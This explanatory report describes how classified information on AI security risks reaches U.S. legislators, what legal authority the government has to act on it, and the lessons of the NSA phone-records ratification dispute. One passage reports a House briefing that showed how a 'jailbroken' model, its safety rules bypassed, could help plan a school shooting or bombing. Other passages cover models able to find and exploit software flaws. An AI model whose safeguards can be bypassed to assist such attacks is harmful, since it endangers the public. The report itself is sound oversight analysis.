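# Classified briefings to legislatures on AI security risks, and the legal authority to act on them

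## How secret information reaches an intelligence committee

Classified briefings are closed sessions in which officials, or company staff with security clearances, give secret information to legislators or their cleared aides. In the United States, the main audience is the two congressional intelligence committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (created in 1976) and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (created in 1977). They oversee the country's intelligence agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's own systems. The secrets they hear now include information about artificial intelligence, such as which computer systems a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) can break into, or how far a rival country's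 developers have progressed. Britain, Canada and Australia also have intelligence committees, which operate under different rules.

*China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that a new CIA unit tells American AI laboratories where China's AI work is advancing and where it is struggling, and that Congress knows about the unit. This secret arrangement raises three questions: whom in Congress the agency must tell, what it may withhold to protect its informants or a company's secrets, and what the law lets the government do with the information.

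### Three meanings of "capability gap"

The CIA unit focuses on the capability gap between countries, meaning the difference in what they can do with AI. "Capability gap" can also mean that government agencies have fallen behind companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the NSA urged "immediate" action in early December 2026 to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. The companies spoke publicly first, but the NSA may have known more than it said, since an agency that reads other people's messages has reasons to keep quiet about weak codes.

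The cryptography warning can also illustrate another gap, between attackers and defenders. A hospital that still runs an older standard is behind any intruder whose AI tools can exploit its weaknesses.

Each kind of shortfall an official might mean involves a different secret. A report on China's laboratories puts at risk sources and methods, the ways an agency obtains its intelligence. A report on what companies can do and agencies cannot will probably contain proprietary information, such as model weights, unreleased test results and trade secrets. Where defenders are behind, the secret may be the security flaw itself, and the people who most need to know about it, such as those who run a hospital's computers, are usually not at the briefing.

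### The duty to inform

The basic duty comes from section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, which requires the President to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of U.S. intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. The President must also ensure that the committees promptly learn of any illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action. But Congress specified that an agency does not need the committees' approval to start an activity, so once it has told them of a plan, it may go ahead even if every member objects.

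Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, extends the duty to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, and to the head of every department or agency "involved in intelligence activities". These officials must keep the committees informed without waiting to be asked, including about any significant intelligence failure. On request, they must also hand over any information they hold about intelligence activities that a committee needs for its work. A report of a significant failure or a significant anticipated activity must be in writing, set out the facts and explain why they matter.

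In 2010 Congress amended the section so that the material a committee can demand expressly includes the legal basis for an activity. In the AI cases, a committee that hears of a secret test, or of a warning to a company, can therefore ask which law allowed it.

Officials owe both duties only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting classified information about sensitive sources and methods, and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", from unauthorized disclosure. Section 3091 narrows this qualification considerably by providing that nothing in the National Security Act of 1947, which contains all these provisions, authorizes an agency to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. Congress did not specify exactly where the limit falls. The most natural reading of the two provisions together is that an agency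 may leave out an informant's name, tell fewer people, or wait for a secure room, but will struggle to justify withholding the finding itself.

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) concludes that classification alone is probably not a legal basis for withholding information from Congress. Members of Congress do not go through security clearance; the executive branch presumes them trustworthy because of their office. But it claims the final say on whether a particular member has a "need to know", and members can argue that their constitutional duties establish that need.

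The weaker point in the system is probably the decision about what to report. The intelligence agencies' own rule, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *ICD 112*, sets a presumption in favor of written notice but allows that not every intelligence activity warrants it. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that each agency decides for itself which of its activities are reportable. An official who does not think a model's new hacking skill is significant will not write a notice, and the committee will have no reason to ask for one.

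Congress has partly closed that gap for controlled access programs, which are intelligence programs with extra limits on who may know of them. Under a neighboring section of the U.S. Code, an agency may not set one up until it has notified the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the party leaders. The Director of National Intelligence must then brief them on every such program at least twice a year, or whenever one of them asks. If an agency moved its AI work into such a program, fewer people in the executive branch would know of it, but the agency would have a firmer duty to inform Congress.

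### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of the U.S. Code, sets separate rules for covert action, which is government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The President must first sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President may put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after the decision. The finding must name the agencies taking part and state whether the plan uses any outside party, which could include a company. It may not authorize any violation of the Constitution or a statute.

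The committees normally receive the finding in writing before the action begins. If the President decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make it essential to limit access to the finding, it may go instead to the Gang of Eight: the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. The President must give those eight a written statement of the reasons. The other committee members must still learn that a restricted notice exists and receive a general description of it. Within 180 days, the President must either give the full committees access to the finding or explain again in writing why access should remain limited. The President may also act without telling any members beforehand, but must then fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion"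 and give reasons for the delay.

Few AI findings fall under section 3093. An operation to sabotage a foreign laboratory's training run while hiding the American role plainly would. The section does not cover an NSA test of what an American company's model can do, because the test is not meant to influence anything abroad and Congress also excluded activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. A President therefore could not rely on section 3093 to restrict the results of such a test to eight people.

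The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes a smaller group, the "Four Corners", which exists by custom rather than statute. It consists of the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The executive may brief them on sensitive matters other than covert action when disclosure might reveal sources and methods, and in certain cases this may satisfy the reporting duty in section 3092. An AI finding that rests on a delicate source may therefore lawfully go to only four people at first, without the written reasons or the 180-day deadline that Congress attached to Gang of Eight briefings.

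### Notices, briefings, hearings and reports

News accounts tend to say that an agency "briefed Congress", which can mean several quite different things.

| Form | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An agency sends a letter about a significant activity or failure | The committee, or a smaller group within it |
| Staff briefing | Officials talk to cleared committee aides | Aides first; members only if the aides tell them |
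| Member briefing | Officials talk to legislators in a secure room | The members who attend, sometimes with aides |
| Closed hearing | Witnesses testify in a formal session without the public | Committee members and the staff they admit |
| Written report with a classified annex | An agency or committee puts the secret part in a separate attachment | Anyone for the open text, cleared readers for the annex |

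A notice can be a simple letter that the NSA's director or legislative affairs chief signs and sends to the intelligence and appropriations committees, according to an internal agency newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*. A classified annex can be more elaborate and contain instructions as well as facts, as the annex to the yearly intelligence bill does.

Staff matter more than the table suggests, but few of them may receive classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House member may have two cleared aides in their personal office, and neither may hold a clearance for Sensitive Compartmented Information, which has tighter access controls than other classified information. A senator may also have two cleared aides, or three if the senator sits on certain committees. Most of the expertise is therefore on the committees' own staff, whose clearances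 the chair controls. A legislator outside the committee who hears a rumor about an AI model may have nobody in the office who can lawfully look into it.

Members of Congress who do not sit on an intelligence committee can sometimes get access to its closed sessions and classified material. In the House, the committee's chair decides, in consultation with the senior minority member, whether another representative may attend a closed session or see the files. The chair can refuse, allow partial access, or offer only a briefing on the material, and the committee decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide. The executive branch can request tighter limits. When the Senate committee shares classified material with another senator, it attaches a notice of the duty to protect the material and records who received what. House members, unlike senators, swear an oath not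 to disclose classified information, but either chamber's ethics committee may investigate a leak.

The intelligence committees do not write most of the laws that govern companies, including AI companies, but Section 3091 gives them a way to refer matters to other lawmakers. Each committee must promptly alert its chamber, or the appropriate committee in that chamber, to any matter relating to intelligence activities that needs its attention. Members decide whether to use this provision.

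### Findings from outside the intelligence agencies

Everything so far depends on the term "intelligence activities", which Congress barely defined. Section 3091 specifies only that it includes covert action and financial intelligence activities. The Congressional Research Service points to a fuller definition in Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies. That definition covers whatever the order allows those agencies to do.

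Suppose three bodies each discover that a new model can break into a widely used operating system without human help. For the NSA, the duty to inform the committee applies fairly clearly, because the NSA is an intelligence agency. To avoid it, the director would need to argue that the test was not an intelligence activity, perhaps because it was routine work to secure government networks. That argument is not absurd, but few directors would want to make it to the committee that oversees them.

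If the Commerce Department makes the discovery, it is much less certain that the duty applies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A technical evaluation by a standards body is not an intelligence activity in any ordinary sense, however alarming the result. The duty could still apply if CAISI ran the test for an intelligence agency as part of that agency's work. It could also apply once CAISI passed the result to the NSA, because the NSA would then have the information in its custody and a committee could ask for it, so long as it concerned intelligence activities.

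If the developer makes the discovery, the reporting statute does not bind it. Sections 3091 and 3092 place duties on the President and government officials, and a private company's test of its own product is not done by or for them. This fits AI poorly because a developer will usually be the first to know what its new model can do. CAISI may find out next if there is an agreement, and the NSA may find out last or not at all. Where agencies are behind companies, the body with the clearest duty to inform the committees has the least information to give them.

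In these cases, the intelligence committees can still invite a company to brief them, and other committees can oversee the Commerce Department through ordinary hearings and requests. But both rely on Congress's general power to investigate, and nobody has to offer the information unprompted.

### Company secrets

Officials who hold a company's test results have a personal reason to be cautious about sharing them. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information they learn through their work in any way "not authorized by law". Violators face a fine or up to a year in prison, and lose their jobs.

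The text of section 1905 leaves some doubt about whether it bars disclosures to a committee. The next two sections of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, on bank examiners and farm credit examiners, expressly except disclosures made at the direction of either chamber of Congress or an authorized committee. Section 1905 has no such exception, and a cautious agency lawyer could infer that Congress omitted it deliberately.

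The Act probably does not shield anything from Congress. The Congressional Research Service found no sign in the legislative history that Congress meant the Act to apply to itself. Federal courts have also held that laws against public disclosure do not justify withholding documents from Congress, because giving them to a congressional requester does not make them public. If an official or company is still nervous, the committee can accept redactions or issue a "friendly subpoena", an order the recipient welcomes because it provides legal cover.

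The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records, but one of its exemptions allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public. Access Reports' *FOIA Commentary* (2000) reproduces a sentence that Congress added to the Act: "This section is not authority to withhold information from Congress." The law firm Covington (2022) likewise concluded that agencies may not use the trade-secret exemption against congressional investigators. In guidance to agencies, however, the Justice Department took the position that "Congress" here does not include an individual member who is not acting as the chair of a committee or subcommittee. Under that reading, an agency may lawfully refuse that member an exempt record.

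Executive privilege is a more serious obstacle. The Congressional Research Service divides it into several claims of differing strength. Courts defer most to a President's need to protect military and diplomatic secrets. They defer less to the privilege for internal deliberation, which covers officials' advice before a decision but not facts that an agency can reasonably separate from that advice. The deliberative privilege would therefore cover a memo on whether to restrict an AI model but not the model's test scores, though the stronger claim could cover the scores if they were a national security secret.

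When such disputes reach court, the outcome depends largely on how badly the committee needs the material. In 1974 a federal appeals court denied a Senate committee access to President Nixon's White House tapes, partly because the House already had many of them. In 2021 the same court allowed a House committee to obtain President Trump's records about the attack on the Capitol. In that case the committee's need was much stronger, and the sitting President supported disclosure.

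### What the government may do, and what the committees may do

Even when a committee is fully briefed, the government may lack the power to act on the information. Statutory authority is power the legislature has given the executive by law. A President can also claim a power by executive order, but an order directs officials, and it can bind a private company only if a statute or the Constitution supports it. Officials can also act by agreement with a company, for as long as the company cooperates.

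American AI policy in 2026 has relied a good deal on the last two. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills in Congress that would give the government power to block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which they thought would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. An administration can evidently do some of this without a statute, but that doesn't show how far it could go against a company that refuses.

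A briefing does not supply missing legal authority. Only Congress as a whole can grant a power by statute, normally with the President's signature, so committee members cannot grant one by listening to a briefing or failing to object.

The committees' simplest other tool is to ask questions, including about legal basis. Their control over funding is a stronger one. Under section 3094, which follows the covert action rules in the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency may generally spend appropriated funds on an activity only if Congress specifically authorized them for it, with exceptions for contingency reserves and for some transfers that the agency reports to Congress. It may not spend anything on an activity for which Congress has denied the funds. The committees can therefore stop an NSA testing program or fund a larger one, but they don't have this control over a company's own research.

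Committees can also draft legislation and issue subpoenas. An individual member generally has no subpoena power, but the Congressional Research Service describes a statute under which seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee, may request information from an executive agency, which "shall" provide it. Members could use the statute to obtain Commerce Department findings that never pass through an intelligence agency. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce such a request. An appeals court let a case of this kind proceed in 2020, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision after the members dropped their suit.

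A single senator can also slow the Senate's confirmation of an agency head by refusing to consent to a quick vote, a tactic called a hold. A senator who has learned something in a closed session and may not repeat it can use a hold to demand an answer or a declassified document without revealing what prompted the demand. Members of the House have no equivalent, because the House does not vote on these nominees.

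## The phone-records program: can a secret briefing supply legal authority?

From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 antiterrorism law. After a leak exposed the program, the government argued that Congress had approved that interpretation by renewing the law, because officials had already briefed its members. The same argument could arise over AI, because an administration may interpret an older statute broadly to cover AI models, as in the 2026 dispute over export law, and then cite its briefings as evidence that Congress agreed.

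The government argued that Congress as a whole had voted, and that the briefings showed what Congress meant by the vote. It did not claim that the briefings themselves had granted the power.

### The secret reading of section 215

Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things", including records. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things it wanted were "relevant to an authorized investigation", such as one into international terrorism. Most people would probably take that to cover the phone records of a suspect and perhaps of the suspect's associates.

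The U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), a public white paper, sets out the reasoning officials used to justify collecting almost everyone's phone records. Terrorists use the phone system, so traces of their contacts lie somewhere in the phone companies' records. Analysts can find those traces only by gathering all the records and searching them. On this reasoning, the whole collection is relevant, even though almost none of it concerns a terrorist. The surveillance court accepted this argument in May 2006, and its judges kept renewing the orders, each of which lasted about 90 days.

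The records listed the numbers on each call, its time and its length, but not what anyone said. Analysts could search them only by starting from a "seed", a number they had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. They could then look at the numbers in contact with the seed, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, but if each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps from a single seed would take in about a million numbers.

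Americans learned of the program on June 5, 2013, according to Judge Gerard Lynch's opinion in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015). That day, The Guardian published a court order to the phone company Verizon, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former government contractor. News reports and lawsuits had touched on bulk collection before then, according to the law journal article *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014). But the court orders, and the reading of section 215 behind them, had stayed secret.

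### Who in Congress could read about it

The law required the Attorney General to send the surveillance court's significant legal decisions to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers. The Justice Department began sending them its main filings on the program in early 2007, according to the white paper, and all four committees had the original application and order by December 2008, when the program was more than two years old.

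Other members waited longer. Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2009, and the House intelligence committee asked for a document describing the program. The Department of Justice (2009) sent a five-page classified paper that December and agreed that all members should have access to it before voting. It wrote that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls within the United States. In the redacted version that the government later released, the department noted that the court had to find the records relevant but did not explain why everyone's records would qualify. A reader would have learned what the NSA was doing but not how contestable its legal basis was.

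The department also required members to read the paper in the committee's secure rooms, for a limited time, with committee staff present. They could not copy it or take their notes away, and the committee's nondisclosure rules applied. Cleared aides to the relevant committees and the party leaders could read it too, but members' personal aides could not. In court, the government did not dispute that members were barred from discussing the program even with their staff. Members could put questions to executive branch officials on call nearby, but not to an outside lawyer.

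The Senate intelligence committee wrote to colleagues on February 23, 2010, to offer the paper, and the House intelligence committee did the same the next day. Congress renewed section 215 before the end of the month.

The following year, the Department of Justice (2011) sent both committees an updated paper on February 2, under the same conditions. The Senate committee offered it to all senators within a week, but the House committee did not share it with other representatives. International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* pointed out that this left out members first elected in 2010, who had not been in Congress to read the earlier version. The surveillance blog emptywheel's *After Lying in a Closed Surveillance Briefing in 2011* describes one other chance for them, a closed briefing that the FBI's director and general counsel held on May 18, eight days before the Senate's final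 debate. It reports that 48 of the 435 representatives attended.

### Senator Wyden and "secret law"

By May 2011, Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had served on the Senate intelligence committee for ten years. He knew how the government interpreted section 215 of the Patriot Act but could not tell the public. In a speech on May 26, which his office published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), he warned that when Americans find out about that interpretation, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He told the Senate that it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and that many members had not read the one that mattered.

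Wyden called this "secret law", meaning an official interpretation that determines what the government does but that citizens cannot read. He accepted that agencies must hide sources and methods, but he objected to hiding what the government thinks a statute allows, because voters then cannot judge whether to keep the statute or the legislators who support it.

Wyden and Mark Udall of Colorado, another Democrat on the committee, proposed an amendment that would have required the Attorney General to publish the official interpretation of the Act without describing any particular program. The Senate was using a small-business bill to carry the renewal, so the Congressional Record prints their exchange with the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, under the title *Small Business Additional Temporary Extension Act of 2011* (2011). Feinstein promised a hearing, and the majority leader agreed to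 work toward a later vote if the hearing did not satisfy Wyden and Udall. Wyden withdrew the amendment. The Senate had already voted 79 to 18 that morning to limit debate, and Congress extended section 215 to June 2015.

The two senators tried again in March 2012 with a letter to the Attorney General, quoted by Common Dreams (2012). They wrote of "a significant gap" between what most Americans thought the law allowed and what the government secretly claimed it allowed. Such a warning could prompt another senator to read the paper in the secure room, but it could do little for voters, who had no way of knowing which power the two senators meant.

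### The ratification argument

In the white paper, which it issued two months after the leak, the government argued first that the words of section 215 allowed the program. If a court had any doubt about the words, it offered a second argument, known as ratification:

1. When Congress reenacts a statute without change, courts presume that it has adopted the existing interpretation, so long as it knew of that interpretation. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978).
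2. Since 2006, the surveillance court had interpreted section 215 to allow bulk collection.
3. Congress knew this, because four committees had the court's decisions and other members could read the classified papers.
4. Congress then renewed section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011 without changing it.

Some further evidence of approval came from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which considered amendments to section 215 in 2009 and 2011 and wrote each time that they were not meant to restrict anything the surveillance court had approved.

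The third step is the weakest. The white paper says in its summary that all members had access to the information, but its footnote on the 2011 paper mentions only senators.

### The judges who accepted it

The surveillance court endorsed the argument in August 2013. It reasoned that the number of members who had read the papers did not matter, because courts look at what Congress does as a body and every member had been given the chance to read them. The court inferred this from the Justice Department's 2011 letters, apparently unaware that the House committee had not passed the paper on.

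In December 2013 Judge William Pauley, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's suit over the collection of its own call records, in the first ruling in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*. He knew that dozens of new House members had never had an opportunity to see the paper, and he called this "problematic". He still found ratification, because the executive had done everything that Congress's own system for overseeing secret surveillance required of it. Pauley did not think the executive should lose its program if a House committee then failed to inform the House.

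Pauley also doubted that members knew as little as some later claimed. Representative James Sensenbrenner told the court that he had not known the program's full scope and that, if he had, he would not have voted to renew section 215 unchanged. Pauley found this "curious" because Sensenbrenner could have read the first paper and sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which received the surveillance court's significant decisions.

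### Why the appeals court rejected it

In May 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned Pauley's decision and held that section 215 did not authorize the program. Lynch, who wrote the opinion, first considered the word "relevant". The government argued that it could collect records because they might become relevant to some future investigation. Lynch could find no limit to that reasoning, which would equally cover everyone's financial and medical records. The rules on seeds did not fix this problem, because they restricted only searches of the records and the statute's limit applied to collecting them.

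Lynch gave three reasons for rejecting ratification. First, reenactment cannot override a statute's plain meaning. Second, the presumption that Congress knows how others have interpreted a law has limits, especially where officials had deliberately kept knowledge of the interpretation to a minimum. Third, in earlier cases, courts had treated only public interpretations as ratified.

The third reason is that a court cannot infer approval from legislators' silence when the interpretation is secret. Lynch agreed with the government that ratification does not normally depend on how many legislators have read the interpretation. When an interpretation is public, people who dislike it can complain to their representatives, and if nobody does, a court can fairly conclude that it was uncontroversial. Here the public could not object, most members had at best restricted access to a short paper, and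 there was an uproar once the program was revealed. Lynch wrote that finding ratification in these circumstances "would ignore reality".

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent watchdog within the executive branch, had reached the same conclusion in January 2014. In a passage that Techdirt quoted, the board said the reenactment doctrine "does not trump the plain meaning of a law". It was also concerned that applying the doctrine to a secret interpretation would make it harder for the public to know what the law is and hold legislators accountable for their votes.

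It is less clear whether renewing the same words after the leak would have authorized the program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* noted that, with so much now public, a renewal without changes could be considered ratification. Lynch evidently disagreed. He wrote that if Congress reenacted section 215 without expanding it to cover the program, the program would end. On his reading, even fully briefing all 535 members would not have been enough, because the text of the statute did not authorize the program.

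The decision is a limited precedent because it bound only the federal courts in one region and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy called it "mostly symbolic", since section 215 was about to expire and the judges had not ordered the NSA to stop collecting the records.

### The case for keeping the debate secret

The executive's best argument is that an open debate would have made the program ineffective. In the 2009 paper, officials gave the example of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers. Before the attacks, the NSA intercepted seven of his calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. It did not have the number he was calling from and concluded that he was abroad, when he was in San Diego. Bulk records could supply that missing information, but only while people like al-Mihdhar kept using American phones, and debating a bill to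 collect every American's call records would have warned them to stop.

Pauley had accepted a version of this argument before the leak. In 2012, when The New York Times sued to make the classified report to Congress public, he refused to order its release on the ground that it would help adversaries evade surveillance.

Wyden's answer was to publish the law and keep the methods secret. That is hard when a legal interpretation reveals most of the method, as this one did. Still, Congress could have authorized bulk collection in general terms without revealing whether the NSA was using the power or which companies were involved. Foreign targets would have learned only that the NSA might be collecting records in bulk, which is less useful to them than knowing that it was. Either chamber could also have debated the program in closed session, as the House did with surveillance law in March 2008.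 That would have answered the objection that members didn't know about the program, but it would not have informed voters.

Lynch did not deny that the secrecy had understandable reasons, or that national security might require such a program. But he expected Congress to make such a large change only after real debate and in "unmistakable language". If openness makes a program less effective, that is a drawback for Congress to weigh when deciding whether to authorize the program.

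### The USA FREEDOM Act

Congress did so within weeks by passing the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which prohibited bulk collection under section 215 and required the government to use a specific search term, such as a phone number, when it asked for records. The phone companies kept the records, and the government needed the surveillance court's approval to obtain them. The PCLOB later concluded that Congress had authorized this replacement program by statute, a conclusion it had not been able to reach about the old program.

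Congress passed the Act easily in 2015, but Snowden had already revealed the program, so this does not prove that Congress could have held the same debate safely in 2009. The Act did provide an unusually clean test of what the program had lacked, which was clear authority in statute. It let the NSA continue bulk collection for a 180-day transition, and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the Second Circuit to stop the collection. Lawfare (2015) reported that the court refused because Congress had now authorized the collection by statute until November 29.

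## Briefings beyond the intelligence committees, 2023 to 2026

Senate leaders began the AI briefings by inviting all 100 senators to hear from officials together, whereas most members of Congress had to seek out the secret paper on phone records. By 2026, AI companies were giving some of the most closely watched briefings, and Democrats, now in the minority, were asking for sessions that the administration did not have to hold.

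### The 2023 briefing for all senators

On July 11, 2023, the Senate held its first classified briefing for all its members on AI and national security. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, organized it with three other senators from both parties. He told the Senate that day that lawmakers were "starting very close to step 1", according to the Congressional Record.

The speakers were Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense; Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director; Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, who led the agency that analyzes satellite imagery; and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief AI officer. Schumer thanked them by name the next day, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record (2023), and said roughly 70 senators had attended. He called the session "a candid wake-up call" and predicted that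 action on AI would take months, not years.

Other senators were less sure what they had learned. In The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*, Markwayne Mullin, a Republican from Oklahoma, described the briefing as an introduction at "a 30,000-foot level". Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, left more worried and convinced that the Senate needed to legislate, but he saw no agreement between the parties on how. Marco Rubio said he did not yet know enough about AI to understand what Congress would be regulating, although as the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee he had access to more classified material than almost anyone else in the room.

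Much of what senators told reporters was already common knowledge, such as that chatbots tend to give wrong answers that sound sensible. The senators may have been discreet about the rest, but Mullin's description suggests that the officials kept the classified part fairly general, as one would expect with 70 listeners who mostly had no background in the subject.

Schumer held nine forums with outside experts that year, and his group of four senators later published a policy roadmap. He then met Senate committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. None of this produced a law that lets the government test a frontier model or block its release. In September 2026, more than three years after the briefing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*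 still found no consensus in Congress and a President opposed to regulation. The briefing may have persuaded some senators that there was a problem, but it could not settle their disagreements.

### Company briefings to a House committee

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees the department responsible for civilian cyber defense. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos Preview model from public release because it could quickly find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was releasing its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages to different groups of users. A committee aide said the briefings covered what such models mean for critical infrastructure and touched on a White House memo about distillation by Chinese companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee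 over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and one for the White House.

It is unclear what in these sessions was a state secret. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and a developer's own test results are more naturally proprietary. The companies may have discussed something an agency had told them, or the committee may have chosen a classified setting so staff could ask about weaknesses in real systems.

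The following month, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos live to members of the same committee. An aide who attended told Government Executive that the executives showed how the model finds software flaws and reasons about them (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). Members asked about keeping the American lead over China in computing power, safeguards for future models, and what the technology meant for state governments and water systems. They also asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department was affecting the use of its models elsewhere in government. News accounts did not describe this session as classified.

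No statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to report anything to Congress, so each company could decide when to brief it and what to show. Anthropic also had something at stake, because the Defense Department had labeled it a "supply chain risk" and was trying to stop the department's suppliers from using its products. The committee aide concluded from the demonstration that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models. That may well be correct, but a company offering such a model would also want a committee to reach that conclusion.

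A live demonstration is good evidence that a model can do something, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails, how much it adds to what a skilled hacker could already do, or whether a determined user could get past the company's safeguards. To judge those things, the committee would need test results from someone other than the developer, or would need its own staff to try the model. Congress is badly placed to have its staff test models. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported for NPR that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate.

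Members of the House committee reacted most strongly to a different session, held the same week as the April briefings. It showed them how a person could plan a school shooting or a bombing with a "jailbroken" model, one whose safety rules someone has bypassed. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, was struck that most of what he had seen was "readily off the shelf", and said Congress was "light years behind". Members could discuss what they had seen with reporters straight afterward.

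### The agency that had no access

One question at the May demonstration was about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian government networks and private infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. Anthropic had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos Preview, a company official said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But later in April, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA did not have access to the model. More than 40 companies and other organizations did, and most were using it to look for security flaws in their own networks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was also reportedly evaluating the model.

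*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the NSA was also using Mythos, even though its parent, the Defense Department, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The country's main civilian cyber defender therefore had less capability than a military intelligence agency and some of the companies that look to that civilian agency for advice.

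Nobody has fully explained why. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the second Trump administration, and the President had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". These constraints may have made the agency slow to ask.

CISA has since gained access to Mythos. In June, officials were discussing whether to have the agency coordinate Mythos scans across the civilian government, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). On June 17, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency had received the model about a week earlier, but without clear guidance from the White House. By early July it was scanning government code for flaws, according to sources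 cited in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CPO Magazine reported an anonymous claim that the agency's staff had already found a "large number" of flaws.

Meanwhile, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer model, in late June amid the same supply chain dispute, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

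CISA knew from early April roughly what Mythos could do but waited about two months to use it, so a briefing did not replace access to the model. Congress did not have to pass a law to fix this, because Anthropic was willing to share the model and the White House eventually agreed. The House committee's questions may have helped, but the White House's national cyber director had been negotiating access for civilian agencies since April. But such arrangements last only while both sides want them to, as parts of the NSA found out.

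### The requests of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Schumer, by then the minority leader, asked for another classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to cover three subjects, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a staff report on the New York news site FingerLakes1.com:

- how the administration tests frontier models before release and assesses severe risks;
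- what it is doing to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and other critical technology from China;
- how it plans to defend hospitals, water systems, power grids, schools, elections and telephone networks against attackers who use AI.

Some companies knew more than the Senate did about the administration's framework for testing AI models. The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and sent in edits, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). The framework was still secret on October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to officials to ask how much the industry had influenced it.

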